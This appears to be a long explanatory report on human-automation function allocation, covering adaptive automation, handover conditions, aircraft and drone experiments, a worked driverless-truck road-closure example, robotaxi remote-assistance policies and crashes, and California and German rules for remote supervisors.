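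Finally, the system can use a model of the operator to predict overload. The model might estimate how long each task takes, or how much two tasks interfere. According to a theory by Wickens, tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, so reading a message while listening to a report is harder than steering while listening. If two trucks will reach the closure in four minutes, the software could clear the assistant's queue now. The prediction depends on the model's accuracy, and people vary. Jeevanandam and Jain's model of drivers, for instance, could not explain when four of their 16 participants switched the automation on or off.

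Whatever the trigger, the system also needs a rule for giving work back. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that the automation should do less when things are quiet, to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range. If the system takes over work and gives it back at the same threshold, small fluctuations can make it switch repeatedly. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

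Designers can reduce this by using two thresholds, for example taking work away when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and returning it only when that figure falls below 50%. They also need to account for the time spent switching. If handing a task over and taking it back requires ten seconds of the operator's attention, and the automation saves a fifth of their time while it has the task, the handover saves time only if the automation keeps the task for more than 50 seconds.

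### When work can move at all

A trigger only identifies when a change would be useful. Inagaki points out that if a machine is to take over a function completely, it must be able to replace the person completely. The same applies in the other direction, and a safe handover needs several other things as well:

- The party taking over can perform the whole function in the current conditions, with the controls available to it.
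- It has the information it needs, or can get it in time.
- It can take over before the next decision is due.
- The person can tell who has the function at every moment.
- The vehicle can reach a safe state if nobody takes over.

These conditions rule out many switches. The remote assistant for our truck has no steering wheel, so the software cannot hand over the steering, however badly it is driving. It can let the assistant choose a path, because the truck is stationary and the assistant has time to look. For drivers, Halin and colleagues point to a proposed diagnostic take-over request, in which the car uses the driver's reaction to predict whether the take-over will be risky. If so, the car could keep control or stop.

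### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a performance trigger on 16 people aged 18 to 28. Each participant supervised one drone and one ground vehicle in a simulated reconnaissance mission lasting five minutes. They had to do several things at once:

- identify 20 targets found by the drone, each within six seconds
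- send the ground vehicle onward or reroute it at each of seven stops
- respond to their own call sign on the radio, and answer questions about the situation
- press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, which happened eight times

In the manual missions, participants got no help. In the static missions, software took over identifying the targets halfway through for every participant. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed too few of the first four map changes (the threshold was 50%). Participants did four missions of each kind.

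| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation beat manual work on every measure in the table. Adaptive automation also beat static automation on map changes and workload, but the difference in answers to questions was not statistically significant. The article gives the extra gain in map changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another, and its percentages support the lower figure.

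Better timing cannot explain why participants did better with adaptive automation than with static automation. They did so poorly in the first half that the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those missions they got the same help at the same moment as in the static ones. The statistical results were the same when the researchers left out participants who had done a mission without triggering the software. The difference may be chance, or participants may have reacted to something else about the missions. The experiment gives good evidence that taking over one task helps an overloaded operator with the others, but weak evidence that the software should wait for signs of trouble.

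In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task*, Wilson and Russell (2007) trained neural networks to recognise high workload from the physiological signals of people supervising simulated drones. Performance improved when the system gave help in response to those signals, and the benefit was larger when the researchers tailored the system to the individual. This fits Inagaki's warning that an algorithm built for an average operator may suit neither people with attention to spare nor people at their limit.

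### Cars that adapt to the driver and the road

Halin and colleagues want a car to adjust its automation continuously to the driver's condition, the difficulty of the road and what the software can do there. They express the last of these as a number *V* from 0 (no automation) to 1 (full automation), and the share of the driver's resources available for driving as *D*, also from 0 to 1. For a road of given complexity, they define the combined deficit as

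(1 − *V*) + (1 − *D*) − 1 = 1 − *V* − *D*

If the deficit is positive, the driver and car together cannot do all the driving, and the car should take an action such as making a safety stop. Suppose a tired driver has a *D* of 0.3 on a clear motorway where *V* is 0.8. The deficit is −0.1, so the two can just manage. If heavy rain disables some of the automation and *V* falls to 0.5, the deficit becomes 0.2. The car should start looking for somewhere to stop, because asking this driver to take over would not eliminate the deficit.

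The sum assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly and are good at different things. If both are poor at spotting cyclists, adding their abilities together does not make either more likely to notice one. More automation can also make the driver less attentive, as Halin and colleagues acknowledge. If *V* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but *D* then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the sum does not change. The framework is a proposal, and they say researchers still have to find reliable ways to estimate the numbers and test how those numbers relate to risk.

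A car can also avoid a sudden handover by blending the two sets of commands. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe systems that calculate

steering = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × automation's input

λ is the driver's share of the steering, from 1 in a fully manual car to 0 in a fully automatic one, and the system can lower it gradually as the driver gets drowsy. This works well when the driver and the automation steer roughly the same way. But if the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid a tyre in the lane and the automation steers 10 degrees right, then with λ at 0.5 the two inputs cancel and the car hits the tyre. In an emergency, either the driver or the automation therefore needs full control.

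### Giving the machine the final decision

Many designers follow a principle called human-centred automation, under which a person always keeps final authority over the machine. Inagaki argues that this is sometimes unsafe, and his main example is an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule uses a speed called V1, which the crew works out from the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should abort the take-off if an engine fails below V1, but continue if it fails above V1 because there may no longer be enough runway to stop.

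The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false. Inagaki built a probability model that includes these errors and the losses from wrong or late decisions. It gives a different answer at different speeds:

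1. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority, because there is time to check the alert.
2. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
3. Between the two, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simplified calculation gives the reason. Let *f* be the probability that an alert is false, *h* the probability that the pilot reacts too late to a real failure, *R* the loss from aborting needlessly and *L* the loss from aborting too late. If the pilot would catch every false alert and the computer none, the computer does better when

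(1 − *f*) × *h* × *L* > *f* × *R*

If one alert in 20 is false and a late abort is five times as bad as a needless one, the computer should decide whenever the pilot has more than about a 1% chance of being late. That chance is tiny early in the take-off run and grows as the aircraft approaches V1.

In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, giving the pilot a better display did not, on its own, make decisions as accurate as moving authority between person and computer did. Current displays warn of an engine failure and leave the pilot to remember whether that means stopping or going. Inagaki found that for the pilot to keep authority throughout, the display would have to show "Go" or "Abort" instead. The case for moving authority still depends on numbers such as the computer's false alert rate, because too many false alerts would remove the computer's advantage.

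Some combat aircraft already work this way. If one is about to hit the ground, its automatic collision avoidance system warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, points out that airliners' ground-proximity systems give their most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds ahead, whereas a car may warn its driver only a few seconds before a collision. Drivers also have much less training than pilots, so the argument for letting the machine act is stronger in cars.

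Machine authority can also be very limited. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by applying full thrust, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. A pilot who wants maximum climb has no use for speed brakes, so the automation would only have completed what the crew was trying to do.

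### Surprise and confusion about who is in control

A system that changes its own behaviour can surprise its operator, even if each change follows a sensible rule. During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A330 deliberately reduced one engine to idle to test the autopilot. The autopilot had just calculated how to level off from a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which the aircraft could manage only with both engines. It switched to its levelling-off mode without the crew realising, and kept raising the nose to maintain the planned climb. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 30 degrees up and he could not recover.

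In the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya the same year, the pilot accidentally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then tried to land without cancelling the order correctly. As he pushed harder to descend, the automation worked harder to climb, until the aircraft stalled. Both cases involved ordinary autopilots. Adaptive systems could make such conflicts more common because their behaviour also depends on estimates of the operator's state, which the operator cannot see. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) consider adaptive systems necessary for safety but warn that people may not accept them.

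A display that shows whether the operator or the vehicle is responsible for each function, and why that has changed, would reduce the confusion. Asking the operator to confirm every change would be even clearer, but it would add work just when the change is meant to reduce it.

Accountability is harder to assign. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports a talk in which Pritchett noted that US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is remote. She said a pilot can delegate authority to the automation, but not responsibility. Adaptive automation, however, may take authority that the pilot never delegated. Holding the pilot accountable for what happened next would be unfair, as it would be for anyone without usable authority. The manufacturer that chose the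 trigger for the change, and the operating company that accepted it, should answer for that period. To apply this after an accident, investigators would need a record of whether the pilot or the automation had control at each moment.

### Calling a play

Playbook delegation is a compromise in which the operator decides when to hand over work but does not have to explain it from scratch. The name comes from sports teams, whose members rehearse plays so that a captain can start one with a few words. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) compares using this kind of interface to a supervisor instructing a human subordinate in a shared language.

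Our truck's company could define a play called "road closed". When the dispatcher calls it, the software warns the company's other trucks, reports the closure to the road authority and plans detours. The dispatcher can leave the details to the software or add a limit such as "no bridges under 4.5 metres". The dispatcher gives one command instead of a dozen, and knows what will happen because the company agreed the play beforehand.

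*A Flexible Delegation Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, and did best when they could use both automated plays and manual control of each robot's route, although having both slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, flexible interfaces helped people who had four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight. With more robots, people may have been too busy to use the extra choices, which is the problem Rouse described.

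The naval interface by van Tuijn and colleagues also limits what can change during a mission. They propose that crews choose beforehand which actions the boats may carry out automatically, and lock critical ones to the "human-approved" mode so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution under pressure. This is sensible, but in that mode the system acts anyway if nobody answers before a countdown ends, so the lock guarantees human approval only if the designers remove the countdown. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion over who is in control as a disadvantage of having several modes.

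Plays cannot cover every situation. The "road closed" play assumes that trucks can turn off before they reach the closure, so it would not help a truck already trapped between the van and a queue of traffic. The dispatcher would then have to give separate instructions, and would have had less practice at this than if they had never had the play. Some decisions, such as braking for the van, must be made too quickly for anyone to call a play.

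## How designers work out an allocation, with a worked example

Before a company can write plays or set triggers for switching, it has to decide who normally does what. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019), in *Function Allocation Considerations in the Era of Human Autonomy Teaming*, reviewed the methods available and found that most documented projects used only one. They recommend combining four activities:

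1. Analyse what the operation demands.
2. Propose several ways of dividing the work.
3. Examine how the people and machines depend on each other, both in routine conditions and when something unexpected happens.
4. Explore the trade-offs between the alternatives.

They argue that this reveals considerations designers tend to miss if they rely on the Fitts list or a scale of automation levels.

The truck at the road closure can illustrate all four, starting with an easy version. It is a dry afternoon, only one truck is involved, and the remote assistant has two years' experience. The van and cones block every lane. A worker is waving traffic along the hard shoulder to an exit 200 metres beyond the van. The truck may not use the hard shoulder without permission. The times and staffing figures below are assumptions.

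### Analysing the demands

Designers usually use task analysis for the first activity. In hierarchical task analysis, they take a goal, such as getting the truck safely past the closure, and break it into smaller tasks until a single party could do each one. They also record the information each task needs and the time available for it. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) offers a version for people without a background in human factors. It guides them through reviewing the existing system, designing the allocation and assessing the risks of the result.

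For the closure, the analysis produces six functions:

| Function | Complexity | Time budget | Training a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the obstruction | Low: something solid is in the lane | 4 seconds, shared with stopping | Practice at watching the road for hours |
| Stopping | Low | The same 4 seconds | Remote driving |
| Interpreting the scene | High: the van, cones and worker make sense only together | 2 minutes, shared with approving | Experience of roadworks, and of what the cameras miss |
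| Choosing a detour | Medium: many constraints, but most are on record | 10 minutes | Knowledge of the routes and of the software's limits |
| Approving the use of the shoulder | High: depends on the interpretation and on what is out of view | The same 2 minutes | Certification for this kind of approval |
| Driving along the shoulder | Medium | Under a second for each correction | Remote driving |

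The two minutes are a limit that the company has set because the truck is standing in a live lane.

The result depends on how finely the designers split the work. If they had listed "dealing with the closure" as a single function, it would have been highly complex and due within four seconds, and neither the software nor a person could have done it. Splitting it removes most of the problem, because the software can brake without understanding why the van is there.

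### Proposing alternative divisions

The designers then write down several complete divisions, so that they have something to compare with their first idea. Three plausible ones for the closure are:

- Remote driving: the software stops the truck, then a person interprets the scene and steers along the shoulder over the data link.
- Remote assistance: the software does all the driving, an assistant interprets the scene and approves the path, and a dispatcher chooses the detour.
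- Software first: the software does everything, and if it is not confident, the truck waits for a crew to drive out.

This step produces a matrix with a row for each function and a column for each division. Each cell names who does the work and who has authority over it.

As a first check, the review article *Requirements for effective function allocation* requires that each party be capable of every function it receives, both individually and all together. These functions include teamwork, the extra coordination that dividing the work creates. Under remote assistance, for example, the assistant has to interpret the scene, approve the path, tell the dispatcher that the truck is about to leave the motorway and record the decision. Each task is easy, but the assistant may not be able to finish all four in two minutes, so the designers might have the software record the decision instead.

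Sometimes neither a person nor the software can perform a function acceptably. The designers then have to change the function or remove the need for it.

### Examining who depends on whom

For the third activity, designers can use coactive design's interdependence table, which lists what each party needs from the other. Roth and colleagues' inclusion of unexpected conditions matters here, because a division that works on an ordinary day can fail when a camera freezes. Part of the table for remote assistance might look like this:

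| Function | What the other party must provide | What could go wrong, and what the design then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the scene (assistant) | Live video, and how the software has classified the van and the worker | The video freezes: the screen must show how old the picture is |
| Approving the shoulder (assistant) | The exact path, with the parts that the cameras cannot see marked | The worker changes the signal: approval must lapse if the truck has not moved within 20 seconds |
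| Driving along the shoulder (software) | A speed limit, and a command to stop if necessary | The link drops: the software must already have an instruction to stop or to continue to the exit |

An example from military drones shows what happens when designers neglect this step. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes an alert that warns MQ-9 Reaper pilots that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The alert can have different causes. The aircraft will correct itself if it is in a mode that temporarily puts speed ahead of altitude, but not if the problem is that the speed lever isn't fully forward. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to check several other displays to find the cause, although the system already has the information to tell the two apart.

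### Weighing the trade-offs

Designers can compare alternative allocations in a computer simulation before they build anything. *Measuring human automation function allocation* (2014) does this for an airliner's flight deck during descent, with measures covering eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. It recommends looking at the measures together, since an allocation that does well on one may do badly on another.

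A rough workload calculation for the closure already gives a surprising result. Suppose a remote driver spends ten minutes on each closure, including the time to connect and get used to the camera view. Under remote assistance, the assistant spends two minutes and the dispatcher three, which makes five. Under the software-first division, four closures in five need no staff at all, but the fifth takes up 90 minutes of a crew's time. The average is therefore

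0.2 × 90 = 18 minutes per closure.

The division with the fewest human decisions uses the most staff time, and it leaves one truck in five standing on the motorway until the crew arrives. If the software improved enough to need a crew for only one closure in 20, average staff time would fall to 4.5 minutes, slightly less than for remote assistance. But trucks would still occasionally block the motorway for a long time, and the company might reject the division for that reason.

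The result depends on the assumed times, so designers also test with operators. *The machine as a partner* (Boy and Morel, 2022) describes a method called PRODEC, which combines scenario-based design with simulations that include human operators during development. The truck company could show its assistants recordings of real closures and measure how long they take and how often they are wrong. If one assistant in ten needed four minutes, the two-minute limit would be unrealistic and the designers would have to return to the previous step.

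Suppose the tests favour remote assistance. The assignments and reasons would then be:

- The software detects the obstruction and stops the truck. Four seconds is too short to involve anybody else.
- The remote assistant interprets the scene, because people understand a worker's gestures better than the software does and the truck is already stationary.
- The software lists the detours that the truck can physically use, and the dispatcher chooses one. Software can check the height of every bridge, while the dispatcher knows which customer can wait.
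- The remote assistant approves the use of the shoulder. This sets aside a safety rule, so it needs someone who has the authority to do so and can answer for it.
- The software drives along the shoulder at 10 km/h. If the assistant takes three seconds to notice a problem and send a stop command, the truck travels about eight metres in that time, so the software must be able to stop for obstacles by itself.

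### Changing one factor at a time

The designers should also check whether the assignments still work in harder conditions. The table changes one condition of the easy version at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Function | Easy version | Night and rain | Ten trucks at once | Newly trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software | Same | Same | Same |
| Stopping | Software | Same, from a lower speed | Same | Same |
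| Interpreting | Assistant | Same | One assistant for all ten | New assistant, with a senior colleague confirming |
| Choosing a detour | Dispatcher, from the software's list | Same | Software plans for all ten, dispatcher approves the plan | Same |
| Approving | Assistant | Crew at the scene | Same, truck by truck | Senior colleague |
| Driving along the shoulder | Software | Same | Same | Same |

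Suppose that at night in the rain the sensors detect the van at 120 metres instead of 200, and the truck needs 150 metres instead of 100 to stop from 90 km/h. It would hit the van. Giving the braking to a remote operator would not help, because the operator would see the van no sooner and would react later. The truck has to drive more slowly. At 55 km/h it could stop in about 56 metres, which restores a time budget of just over four seconds. The engineers have to set that limit before the truck leaves the depot.

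The approval does move to a crew member, because the assistant can no longer tell from the video whether the shoulder is clear. In the first version of this example, the truck hit an unlit generator there. A crew member can check the shoulder by walking the 200 metres with a torch, but must first travel to the site.

When ten trucks meet the same closure, one assistant can interpret it once for all of them. Handling ten separate requests at two minutes each would take three free assistants four rounds, or eight minutes. Each truck still needs its own approval, because someone could walk onto the shoulder between one truck and the next. The software takes on more of the choice of detours, because a dispatcher who picks the best route for each truck in turn could send all ten down the same village street.

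Which operator receives a request may also matter. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) compared random and adaptive assignment of robot failures to local and remote operators. Adaptive assignment raised the teams' success rate from 69% to 85% and cut the average length of a failure from 313 seconds to 258. Local operators succeeded almost every time under both arrangements, while remote operators improved from about 41% to 55%. The experiment used robots rather than trucks, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't treat its assistants as interchangeable when several trucks need help.

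Having a newly trained assistant is no reason to let the software approve its own use of the shoulder, because the software is no better than before. A senior colleague gives the approval instead and also confirms the interpretation. This could easily take three minutes instead of two, so the company must either accept a longer wait or keep new assistants on quieter routes. Once the assistant has passed a test on enough recorded closures, the company can return both functions to the assistant.

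Most of these changes move work from one person to another. Only the choice of detour moves towards the software, and no task moves from the software to a person. Detecting, stopping and driving stay with the software because a remote person would be too slow in every version.

### When a complex decision has little time

Reassigning the work does not solve the problem in the night-time version, where the truck is standing in a live lane in the rain and drivers behind may see it late. It cannot safely wait an hour for a crew, or perhaps even two minutes for the assistant. If the company decides that the truck must be out of the lane within 30 seconds, the decision is more complex and there is less time to make it.

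This conflict is worse on warships. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) consider a crew member who has to take over a normally automated task at short notice after battle damage. Besides lacking practice and situation awareness, as Bainbridge described, the crew member may have no defined correct response and may do the task only as a secondary duty. Frizell and Weir therefore advise designers of highly automated warships to avoid the equivalents of SAE Levels 3 and 4 where possible. They describe Level 3 as requiring constant monitoring, which is a feature of Level 2, but their objection to handing over complex situations at short notice doesn't depend on that description.

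Under their advice, designers can either keep a person continuously involved or automate the whole task. Other solutions change different parts of the time-budget inequality.

Stopping the vehicle is the most common option. It increases the time budget, which rose from four seconds to two minutes when the truck stopped for the van. But an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a truck stopped in a dark motorway lane faces a new deadline because another vehicle could hit it.

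The company can also narrow the operational design domain so that the decision seldom comes up. It could keep its trucks off this motorway on wet nights, or use only roads whose operators announce closures electronically. The company loses some business with these restrictions, so they make most sense for conditions that are dangerous but uncommon.

If engineers decide in advance what a vehicle may do, people don't have to assess the situation and choose a response when time is short. For example, the engineers could permit a truck that has stopped in a live lane at night to pull onto the nearest shoulder without waiting for approval. Because of the generator, they would limit this to ground that the truck's sensors have clearly shown to be empty. People still make the complex judgement, as they do when they program a car to slow down outside a school, but they can write rules only for situations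 they have thought of.

Adding staff reduces the time a request waits for an assistant, but not the time the assistant takes to answer it. Suppose a request waits 60 seconds and the assistant then takes 70 seconds to answer. The total of 130 seconds exceeds a time budget of 90 seconds. If extra staff cut the wait to five seconds, the answer arrives after 75 seconds, which is within the budget. No number of extra staff could meet a budget of 30 seconds, because answering alone takes 70.

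For the truck in the rain, deciding in advance is probably best. Once the truck is on the shoulder, the assistant has several minutes to interpret the scene, and a crew can come out if needed. If the sensors can't confirm that the shoulder is empty, the company should keep the truck off that road on wet nights.

### How 27 experts divided the work of drone crews

Real design projects have less tidy information. In a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Cook and Smallman looked at how one person might supervise several uncrewed vehicles about 20 years in the future. Nobody did that job yet, so instead of observing it, they interviewed 27 people with experience of uncrewed vehicles over four months in 2012. Each group built on the previous group's work.

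The first six experts checked a draft matrix of tasks. Its rows covered the roles of vehicle operator, sensor operator and mission commander, and its columns covered the stages of monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. The researchers had made the matrix from sticky notes on butcher paper to show that it was open to change.

Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then allocated the tasks. They marked printouts of the matrix with coloured highlighters, using a scale with five steps. For detecting faults in a vehicle, the steps were:

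1. The person watches all the readings and finds the problems.
2. Automation reports every abnormal reading, and the person decides which ones matter.
3. Automation selects the readings that seem important, and the person approves or dismisses them.
4. Automation decides which readings matter, and the person has a limited time to dismiss them.
5. Automation decides, and the person cannot review the decision.

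The experts did this twice, once for current practice and once for the ideal future arrangement. For the future arrangement, the researchers gave them four criteria: whether the task needs long-term knowledge, whether its rules depend on context, how much information it involves at once, and how serious a failure would be. The experts used these criteria as a guide rather than a strict rule, and discussed their answers as a group.

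The experts rated most current tasks as fully human, including everything the mission commander does. For the future, they wanted automation to take over much of the detecting and assessing. They expected people to stay more involved in deciding what to do, in most of the mission commander's work, and wherever events became more critical.

Finally, eight trainers from a US Air Force site specified what a supervisor would need to know about a fault that automation had detected. They wanted to see the fault's type and severity immediately, but were content to look up details such as exactly how long it was expected to last.

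The allocation is therefore the considered opinion of 13 people from one company. Cook and Smallman did not test it against alternatives, and they acknowledge that today's users cannot fully imagine the future job. They also told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people, not replace them, so it is not very surprising that the experts left the important decisions to people. The criteria also omit the time available for each decision, so the method could have given a person a task they would be too slow to do.

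The interviews are stronger evidence about existing equipment, which the experts knew well. Operators described work that a designer would have missed by looking only at the official task list. They wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to keep track of important readings, and one said that "90% of our training" seemed to consist of working around the system's faults.

### How often researchers test the methods

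It is hard to tell whether such methods lead to good allocations. The nuclear regulator's review of 123 publications, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, sorts the methods by type but does not count how many have been validated. Over 39% were purely qualitative, mixed methods were the second most common type, and nearly 25% were quantitative. The qualitative methods generally rely on expert discussion, operating experience or the kind of thinking a task involves, and don't require designers to measure how well the person or the machine performs. Many of the mixed methods use measurements to validate the allocation.

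The reviewers consider all three types effective, but that is difficult to assess without a validation rate. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, examined 17 studies closely and report that researchers had tested several of the proposed frameworks in simulation, including two that reallocate tasks according to the operator's workload. They do not give an overall validation rate either, or describe a framework whose developers tracked its allocations in everyday use.

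The nuclear reviewers suggest making tests cheaper with simplified simulators. These cover only skill-based and rule-based tasks, which people without specialist training can perform much as professionals do, so researchers can recruit enough participants to compare many allocations. The truck company could use this method to test choosing a detour from a list. It would be less useful for testing how to interpret the closure, because the result depends on what the assistant knows about roadworks.

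## Who decides what today: robotaxis, trucks, drones, ships and military vehicles

Few companies or governments have published an analysis like the one for the road closure. In most vehicles, the division of work comes from a company policy, a law or a military directive, and its authors also had to think about cost, liability and politics. Even so, complexity, tempo and training explain much of how each sector divides the work:

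| Sector | Who controls movement | Who can permit or stop an exception | Who answers first | What weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis and driverless trucks | Software | A remote assistant, though the software can refuse | The company | Tempo for driving, complexity for exceptions |
| Delivery drones, under the US proposal | Software | A flight coordinator | The operating company | Training: nobody flies by hand |
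| Autonomous ships | Software or crew | The master, on board or ashore | The master and the shipowner | Complexity, with time to consult a person |
| Air-defence weapons | Software, once someone switches it on | The operator | The commander and operator | Tempo |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft in trials | Software | A pilot or another aircraft's crew | The same people and their commanders | Tempo, and the pilot's workload |

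### What remote staff may do to a robotaxi or truck

American robotaxi and truck companies all leave the ordinary driving to software. They differ over what a remote person may do when the vehicle gets stuck. Interiano's reply to Markey for Aurora, together with the letters from six other companies, gives these limits:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Impossible by design |
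| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Impossible by design |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Impossible by design |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Not allowed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Not allowed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Not allowed, but a specialist can prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
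| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or nudge the car a short way forward or back | Allowed as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Under the first six policies, an unusual manoeuvre normally goes ahead only if the person approves it and the software accepts it. May Mobility's assistant, for example, can permit the vehicle to depart from its usual behaviour, but the software can reject, adjust or delay the manoeuvre. As the school-bus case in Austin showed, this arrangement protects better against a poor choice of path than against incorrect information.

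Software does the driving because of the tempo, while a person handles unusual scenes because they are complex. Training matters mainly at Waymo, where only the senior team can use the 2 mph tool. The tool moves the car a short distance at fixed steering angles, so the agent controls very little.

Tesla gives its staff much more authority. In its letter to Markey, it describes them as responsible for "ensuring safe trip progression", whereas the other companies emphasise that the software remains responsible for driving safely. Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

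### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Electrek (2026), a news site covering electric vehicles, had counted three crashes by July in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* relays a later count of five, out of 36 robotaxi incidents that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator:

- In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward and the safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
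- In Austin in January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In Houston in May 2026, a car hit a tree stump.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car that had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph.
- In Austin the same month, a car passing between a utility pole and a dumpster hit the dumpster at about 1 mph.

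The public learned about the first two only in May 2026. Until then, Tesla had asked regulators to redact parts of its crash data as confidential business information, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Remote operators were driving in five of the 36 reported incidents, or about 14%, which is a lot for something Tesla describes as rare. If remote driving made up one mile in 1,000, for instance, remote operators would have about 160 times as many reported incidents per mile as the rest of the service. Tesla does not disclose the real share. The comparison would also be unfair, because remote operators drive only when a car needs help, such as in narrow gaps or at construction sites, while the software also drives all the easy miles.

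The speed limit seems to reduce the damage from crashes more than it reduces their number. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of one at 2 mph, but the two August crashes happened well below 2 mph. The operators probably misjudged a gap, which is hard to see through cameras. A person standing beside the car could have judged it better, so Tesla's policy leads to shorter blockages but also some minor collisions. That can be a reasonable trade-off if the speed stays low and nobody is near the car.

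### California's rules for remote staff

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules for automated vehicles, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules allow heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads for the first time. They also set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff in both tests and commercial services.

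Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant may alert the software that it needs to make a safe stop, but anyone who performs part of the driving task in real time counts as a remote driver. Tesla's last-resort control is therefore clearly remote driving. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify because the agent does not steer continuously, but prompting a car to move at a set speed and angle comes close to performing part of the driving task. The classification matters because California's licence requirement, which will apply from July 2028, covers only remote drivers.

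The definitions also leave a small gap in accountability. Police can send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation that a vehicle commits in autonomous mode, while the software is driving. This power began on 1 July 2026, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026). If a remote assistant's wrong answer led a car past a school bus in California, the notice would go to the manufacturer, because the software was still driving. But if a remote driver ran a stop sign, the car would be in neither autonomous mode nor "conventional mode", which requires a driver in the driver's seat. The definitions treat anyone in actual physical control outside autonomous mode as the driver, so the remote driver might have to answer for the violation personally.

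California also gives some authority over fleets to people outside the companies. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the manufacturer then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its vehicles to leave. That limit covers only the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out. The manufacturer must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, a rule that addresses failures like the one that kept a San Francisco dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert, a regulatory tracker, these emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

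Before a company can run driverless tests or a commercial service in California, it must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The section on remote operations must describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delays on the link. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no delay figures, but they would have to give them to the state to operate there without a driver.

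The state also controls when a company can remove the supervisor from the vehicle. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to launch a service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reported in October 2026 that all of Tesla's California robotaxis still had safety drivers, although Tesla was expanding its driverless service elsewhere.

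The mileage requirement alone proves little. If a vehicle has no serious crashes in 50,000 miles, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about

3 / 50,000, or one in 17,000 miles.

Understanding Robots points out that human drivers typically go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. A car could therefore pass this test and still be worse than a human driver, so the rest of the evidence for its safety has to come from the safety case.

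### Germany, Britain and the United Nations

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles with no driver on board to operate in approved areas, provided that each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor's job is more like a remote assistant's and does not require watching the vehicle continuously.

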